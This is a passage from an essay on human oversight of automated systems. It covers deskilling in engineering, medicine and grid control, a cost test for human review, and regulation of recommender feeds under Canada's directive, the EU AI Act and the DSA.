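*AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* (Prevatt, 2026) argues that structural engineers develop judgement by following projects from design through construction and seeing where real conditions differ from their assumptions. But firms increasingly divide this work into tasks such as calculating loads and checking connections, which they can outsource or automate. A young engineer may complete many of these tasks without learning how any of the buildings performed. The firm still has its drawings and calculations, so it may not notice the loss of judgement until a problem arises that its procedures do not cover.

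Prevatt sees AI as continuing a change that began with codes, standards and earlier software, which he accepts have made structures safer. His evidence for the loss of judgement is mainly his own experience and informal conversations with senior engineers. He also points out that builders still put up vulnerable houses in tornado-prone areas, decades after research following a 1970 tornado in Lubbock, Texas, showed practical ways to strengthen them. But this shows that known methods have been slow to reach building codes and the housing industry, which could happen even if every engineer had excellent judgement.

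Older engineering failures give his argument mixed support. The designers of Sleipner A's replacement base benefited from knowing the hand methods used before modern software. But the engineers of the Hartford roof stayed with their project through construction and still dismissed signs that it was sagging too much. Experience with real structures may be necessary for good judgement, but it doesn't guarantee it.

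A firm could test Prevatt's claim by randomly assigning some recruits to follow whole projects and others to do separate tasks. After a few years, it could test both groups on drawings with planted errors. Comparing existing engineers would be cheaper but less reliable, because firms may already give whole projects to the people with the best judgement.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
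|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | The work loses the AI's help | Pilots use it, but the Polish result raises doubts |
| Simulator drills | Equipment, trainers and staff time | Standard in aviation, with little evidence on AI failures |
| Training before access to AI | Trainees go without its help for longer | Mixed |
| Rotation between jobs | Staff have to adjust to unfamiliar work | Weak, with some signs of harm |

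The more AI helps doctors, the more they would miss by regularly working without it. On the Polish figures, AI raised detection by about three percentage points over the same months. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found a gain of about eight points. If doctors did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, they would find adenomas in three to eight fewer patients per 1,000 examined. The loss could be much smaller with X-rays, because a doctor can record her own reading before she sees the AI's.

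However, the Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI, far more than one in ten. If AI still caused their detection rate to fall, doing more examinations without it may not be enough to prevent the problem. Clinics would also have to find out whether doctors search differently when AI is off.

Simulator drills suit control rooms because dangerous faults are rare and nobody can safely create them on a working grid. At the pilots' rate of 16 hours a year, a control room with 20 operators would need 320 staff hours annually, plus trainers and a simulator. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes a 12-hour example course at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Operators first handle a simulated problem without guidance, then practise assessing situations and choosing actions, and finally work through another case.

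The course's designers plan to compare the displays each operator opens with a recommended sequence. If the recommended sequence is alarms, grid diagram, voltage, generation, and an operator opens alarms, voltage, grid diagram, frequency, she has opened three of the recommended displays, added one and missed one. Her content score is therefore 3 / (3 + 1 + 1), or 60%. Two of the three shared displays can be matched in the right order, so her order score is 67%. These scores are useful for familiar faults but less useful for unforeseen ones, because nobody knows the best sequence for these. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies for unforeseen faults.

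Training before access to AI is meant to protect newcomers. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting AI in clinical care until trainees have basic competence. But the less experienced Norwegian doctors gained the most from AI while they used it, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority. A retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, cited in *Reply to Henry and East*, reports that using AI in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. A reasonable compromise is to give trainees AI once they pass a test without it, and to repeat the test afterwards.

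Rotation can broaden people's experience, but it can also make their work harder. In earlier training with four utilities, Fallon's team found that moving operators between workstations made alarms harder to manage. They suggest using the same terms at every station and linking each alarm to a help file. A young engineer would probably develop the judgement Prevatt is concerned about better by staying with one building until it is finished than by moving between tasks.

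### Skills that people can let go

Keeping every old skill would waste time that people could spend learning more useful ones. In their letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that AI may let doctors spend less effort spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter, which they call "skill reallocation". The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than reach definitive conclusions.

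The letter adds that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if AI is absent, degraded or misleading. A hospital can therefore let staff lose a skill only if they no longer need it for the hospital's fallback procedures or to catch the AI's errors.

Spotting growths without AI does not meet this condition. If the software visibly stops, a clinic can postpone many routine examinations. But about 12% of patients in the Polish study had alarm symptoms such as weight loss or signs of bleeding, and some of them could not safely wait. If the software keeps running but stops marking one kind of growth without warning, the doctor's own search may be the only way to find those growths during the examination.

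Operators in a grid control room could probably stop practising switching reactors by hand at great speed once the grid has tested automatic switching that works without the AI. Fast manual switching was no use in the last stage of the 2025 Iberian blackout, which was too fast for any human response. Bainbridge argues that nobody should build a process that can fail within seconds if it cannot have a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Operators still need to know how reactors affect voltage, because they may have to recognise that the automatic switching is making matters worse, and because restoring power after a blackout takes hours of human decisions.

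## High stakes, low stakes and recommender systems

A hospital can justify the cost of keeping overseers skilled, but a film site could not. Film sites use recommender systems, software that ranks or suggests items for users to choose from. In 2018 an article in Communications of the ACM described the stakes of such recommendations as low because people can easily ignore an occasional bad one. That is true of most films and books, but less obviously true of a social media feed that shows a 13-year-old one video after another about losing weight.

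### Six properties of stakes

"Stakes" covers several properties that do not always occur together. The table shows scores for how much each one raises the stakes for a film suggestion, a drug dose and a bridge's load rating (the maximum vehicle weight allowed to cross).

| Property | Film suggestion | Drug dose | Bridge load rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: how much harm an error can do | Low: a dull evening | High: organ damage or death | High: a collapse |
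| Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the harm | Low: she picks another film | High: often nobody can | High: nobody can |
| Freedom to ignore the output | Low: she is free to scroll past it | Medium: a nurse can query it, but a sedated patient can't | High: drivers have to trust it |
| Speed of feedback | Low: she knows within minutes | Medium: hours or days | High: years, or only at the collapse |
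| Whether errors strike many people at once | High: one bad update reaches millions | High: one wrong rule reaches every patient on the drug | High: everyone on the bridge, and other bridges rated the same way |
| Who bears the error | Low: the person who chose the film | High: the patient | High: drivers and passengers |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because one property can matter more than the other five combined. For example, a bad update to a film site affects millions of people at once, but each of them loses very little. The direction of an error also matters. If a bridge's load rating is too high, the bridge can collapse, whereas a rating that is too low diverts lorries until someone corrects it.

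### Is review worth what it costs?

The earlier test for when review helps left out the cost of the reviewer's time. As before, *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *c* the correction rate. If a wrong output causes a loss *L*, and reviewing one output costs *r*, then review gains on average

*e* × *c* × *L* − *r*

per output, as long as the reviewer spoils no right ones. Here are two invented cases:

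| | Drug dose | Film suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error, *e* | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Correction rate, *c* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from an error, *L* | 1,000,000 | 0.50 |
| Average loss that review prevents | 500 | 0.075 |
| Cost of review, *r* | 20 | 1 |
| Net gain per output | 480 | −0.93 |

The film site makes errors 300 times as often, yet paying someone to check its suggestions would waste money. Even if every suggestion were wrong and the reviewer corrected them all, each check would save 0.50 and cost 1. Checking doses is worthwhile as long as more than one in 25,000 is wrong. If the pharmacist wrongly changes one right dose in 1,000, at a loss of 10,000 each, the gain falls only from 480 to about 470.

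The film site still has good reason to check the system as a whole. If it makes 100 million suggestions a day, a change that cuts the error rate from 30% to 29% prevents one million bad suggestions a day. Engineers could spend weeks finding that change and still do far more good than reviewers who checked suggestions one by one.

Money values don't show who pays and who benefits. Suppose a hospital pays for each review but, through lawsuits, bears only 2% of the loss from a wrong dose. Review then saves the hospital 10 per dose and costs it 20. The hospital would save money by stopping reviews, but its patients would lose much more than it saved.

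Putting a money value on harms also makes very different harms interchangeable. On these figures, two million dull films are as bad as one fatal dose, but few people would let a patient die to spare two million others a dull film. The figures also leave out whether anyone agreed to the risk. The film-goer chose to use the site, while the patient may have had no choice of hospital.

### Testing and watching a recommender system

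Companies often test recommender systems by running live experiments on their users. Software randomly assigns each user to the old version or the new one, and analysts compare how often the two groups click, watch or cancel. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in clicks from 5.0% to 5.1% of users, they need about 750,000 people in each group. A large platform can find that many in a day, and few of them will know they took part.

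Testing a dosing model this way in a hospital would be unacceptable, because a patient in the wrong group could die without having agreed to the risk. Hospitals do run randomised trials, but normally after tests on past data, and with ethical review, consent and rules for stopping early.

Platforms can also recognise failure from aggregate statistics, such as a sudden drop in clicks, without identifying individual bad suggestions. This works only if the statistic measures what matters. If a feed holds a sad teenager's attention by showing her more sad videos, viewing time rises and the feed appears to be doing well.

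A hospital should track outcomes too, but it still has to check each dose, because dozens of patients could receive a wrong dose before a monthly figure changed.

The user of a film site both oversees its recommendations and is affected by them. She judges each suggestion well because she knows her own taste, and this takes almost no extra effort because she has to choose a film anyway. Autoplay weakens her oversight because the system starts the next video unless she stops it, instead of only suggesting it.

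A patient can't do the same job, because she has no way of knowing that a dose of 5 milligrams should have been 0.5. A hospital that relied on patients to refuse wrong doses would have almost no oversight.

### Do the settings work?

Most users cannot stop a platform's recommender system, but they can usually adjust it. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) investigated YouTube's controls with data from 22,722 volunteers. Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports that the "dislike" button stopped only 12% of unwanted recommendations and the "not interested" button 11%.

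YouTube replied that the buttons act on a particular video or channel and do not block a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. If so, the researchers counted as failures some videos that the buttons were never meant to stop. But a user who presses "not interested" under a diet video probably wants fewer diet videos, and a button that removes only one gives her little control. The researchers worked for Mozilla, whose Firefox browser competes with one made by Google, YouTube's owner. The experiment is also four years old, so it is poor evidence of how YouTube works now.

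In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms, reached the preliminary view that TikTok's "not interested" button may not be enough to change a user's feed. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's express choice to see less of something.

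Suppose, for example, that a feed adds one point to a topic for each minute a user watches and subtracts two each time she presses "not interested". A girl who watches ten minutes of diet videos and then presses the button leaves the topic with a score of plus eight, so the feed keeps showing it to her. She may have watched because the videos upset her, but the rule counts her minutes as interest.

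TikTok also lets users reset their feeds, but the app then starts counting what they watch again, according to Clubic's *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*. Clubic also reports that the investigators studied TikTok's risk assessments and internal documents and questioned specialists in recommender systems and mental health. The investigators had better access to the algorithm's design than Mozilla's volunteers had to YouTube's, but TikTok has not yet formally answered them. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

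The DSA also obliges TikTok to offer a feed that is not personalised. *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, reports, citing Politico, that a Commission official said only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose this feed. Users may prefer the personalised feed, or they may not know that they have a choice. TikTok could find out by asking a random group of new users to pick one of the two feeds when they sign up. Whatever the reason, so few users choose the alternative that it can't protect many of the people at risk.

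No hospital could accept controls this weak. If a nurse switched off a dosing system for one patient and it still set nine of that patient's next ten doses, the hospital would have to withdraw the system.

### Complaints in place of appeals

People can usually complain about what a platform shows or removes, but this has often been hard work. Reporting illegal content on Instagram or Facebook used to take 11 to 20 clicks, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. Their owner, Meta, has promised the Commission to cut this to two. Users could already appeal when Meta removed their posts, but they couldn't say why they disagreed. Meta will now let them write an explanation and attach up to three files.

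A user who complains about a poor film suggestion doesn't need a personal reply, because they have already moved on. But leaving a complaint unanswered would be unacceptable when an insurer has refused a patient's treatment. Her complaint might improve the system for later patients but leave her untreated, so she needs a reviewer who can change the decision in time.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government grades its automated decision systems by their likely impact and sets the amount of human involvement accordingly. The table follows the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

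| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may | Nobody |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may | Nobody |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board |

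Training requirements also become stricter with each level. Staff need no training at level I. At level IV, they need recurring courses, and the department must be able to verify that they finished them. Outside experts must review systems at levels II to IV, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025).

The directive covers decisions by federal institutions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests, so it doesn't apply to a film site or a bridge design. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only help an officer who makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the grading by having a person make the final decision.

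The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, that departments answer to find a system's level. A score of up to 25% puts a system in level I, and each further quarter raises it by one level. Questions about impact, including reversibility and duration, account for only 52 of the points, while questions about data account for 55. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other points would score 31% and fall into level II, where it could decide alone. A dangerous system would almost certainly get points on other questions too, but good answers there could still keep its total low even if the harm it could do was severe and irreversible.

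Two of the tool's other rules can lower the score. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the instructions tell it to choose the option with the lowest score, so a system can look safer because the department knows less about it. In a second set of questions, a department can earn up to 77 points for safeguards such as consultation and data checks, and if it earns at least 80% of them, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 90 risk points, or 53%, would then drop to 45%. If the tool sets the level from the reduced score, the system would move from level III to level II and no longer need a person to make the final decision. This is reasonable if the safeguards make errors rarer, though they don't make errors easier to undo.

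### The EU's two laws

The EU's AI Act also grades systems by their use. Its high-risk class includes the uses in health insurance, triage, electricity and water discussed earlier and, as Bauer notes, AI for decisions about employment, credit, justice and education. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore generally high-risk, while software that ranks films by a similar method is not. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the class, but the final Act left them out.

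The Act's single threshold is cruder than Canada's four levels. Article 14 partly makes up for this by requiring oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

The DSA regulates recommender systems directly, mainly through four articles:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | Explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing them |
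| 34 | Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess serious risks from their services every year, including risks to children and mental health |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling |

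None of these articles requires a person to approve each recommendation, which fits the cost test. Under them, the platform is the first to oversee the system as a whole, and the regulator checks the platform. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission applied Articles 34 and 35 to TikTok's feed. In the Commission's view, TikTok did not assess the risk properly or do enough to reduce it.

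The strictest duties depend on a platform's size. This makes sense for harms that are small for each user, because the total harm grows with the number of users. But size is a poor guide to severe harms, since a feed with one million users may be just as dangerous to a vulnerable teenager as one with 50 million.

### Small effects on millions of people

Suppose a feed has 50 million teenage users and gives one in 100,000 of them an eating disorder each year. If each of those 500 cases causes a loss of 100,000, the total is 50 million a year. But if every teenager sees 200 videos a day, the loss per video is about 0.000014, so paying a person to review each one would cost far more than the loss it could prevent. A reviewer also might not object to any of them, because the harm comes from seeing hundreds of similar videos in a row.

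The same cost test has a different result when applied to the design of the feed. A change that costs 5 million a year and prevents half the cases has a net benefit of 20 million. The Commission wants TikTok to make changes of this kind. According to Society for Computers & Law, they include relying more on users' stated preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal, making the controls easier to find and testing the algorithm regularly.

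European enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July it reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). The finding about TikTok's recommendations followed on 6 November, more than two and a half years after the proceedings opened.

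The November finding was the Commission's fifth accusation against TikTok under the DSA, and Világgazdaság notes that none had led to a fine. The advertising part of the case ended in December 2025, when TikTok made binding commitments, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. A fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. *Meta faces fines* (2026) reports that the Commission also accused Meta, on 3 December 2026, of doing too little about scam advertisements, but that finding is preliminary too.

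American courts have moved faster, at least for a few people. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Novak Jones, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026).

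Later that month Meta settled with nearly every American state. Novak Jones puts the settlement at up to $18 billion, of which $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put it at $17.1 billion. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Two more young people were due to go to trial in November, but all four companies settled with them, and the next test trials should begin in March 2027.

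The verdict and settlements show that a feed can have high legal stakes, but they are weak evidence of how much harm recommendations cause. The young people in the November case also blamed autoplay and infinite scroll, and the companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict anyone. People close to Meta told AFP that the company had settled that case for business reasons, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). A company may settle to keep its executives from having to testify, even if it expects to win.

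Platforms could produce much better evidence with the kind of live experiments they already run. For example, TikTok could stop using viewing time as a signal for a random half of its teenage users, then compare the two groups' sleep and mood after three months. Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommender systems as a measure platforms can take, so a regulator could reasonably ask for such an experiment.

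### Ranking antibiotics and bridges

Software that ranks films can also rank treatments if it is given different data. Suppose a tool ranks five antibiotics for a patient with sepsis. The doctor can reject the top suggestion, as someone choosing a film can, but she may have only minutes to decide and may not think of a drug that the tool left out, and the patient suffers if the choice is wrong. Given the harm an error could do, a second check by a pharmacist is probably worthwhile, provided that it doesn't delay the first dose.

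A tool that ranks bridges for inspection can miss serious defects without anyone noticing, even though it looks safer because it harms nobody directly. Suppose an owner has 500 bridges and inspects only the 50 that the tool ranks highest. The inspectors get quick feedback on those 50 but none on the other 450. If nine of the 450 have serious defects, the inspections will not find them, and the tool may appear to work perfectly.

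The owner could give five of the 50 places to bridges picked at random from the other 450. With nine of those defective, the five inspections would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. A better safeguard is a maximum interval between inspections, whatever the ranking, which lowers the stakes without changing the software. American federal rules generally set it at two years for routine inspections. The tool can then change only the order within those two years, so a badly ranked bridge waits some months longer instead of indefinitely.

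### Do stakes belong to the technique or to its use?

These cases suggest that stakes depend mostly on how a system is used. In the cost test, the loss *L* depends on what people do with an output and who bears the consequences. It was two million times as large for the dose as for the film, and would be even if the same program produced both. "Recommender system" names a technique, so a regulator can't tell from that label how much oversight a system needs.

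The danger of a technique depends on its audience and subject, which answers the objection that some techniques are dangerous in themselves. A feed trained on viewing time may learn to recommend distressing videos because they hold a teenager's attention, even though nobody designed it to do so. That is a good reason to regulate the use of viewing time. But a feed of cookery videos for adults could use the same signal and do little harm.

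The technique does affect the other terms in the test, namely how often the system is wrong and how easily a person can spot an error. A fluent paragraph from a language model, for example, may be harder to check than a number. Regulators could therefore use the stakes to decide how much oversight to require, and the technique to decide which kind would work.

Grading by use has a practical weakness because uses change. A clinic might buy a tool that predicts which patients will miss their appointments so that it can send them reminders, where an error means one unnecessary text message. If a manager later uses the same list to decide whose appointments to double-book, an error can leave a sick patient without a doctor. A rule that requires a new assessment only after a software update would not cover this change. Canada's directive requires a review when a system's functionality or scope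 changes, but someone at the clinic still has to notice that the list is being used for a second purpose.
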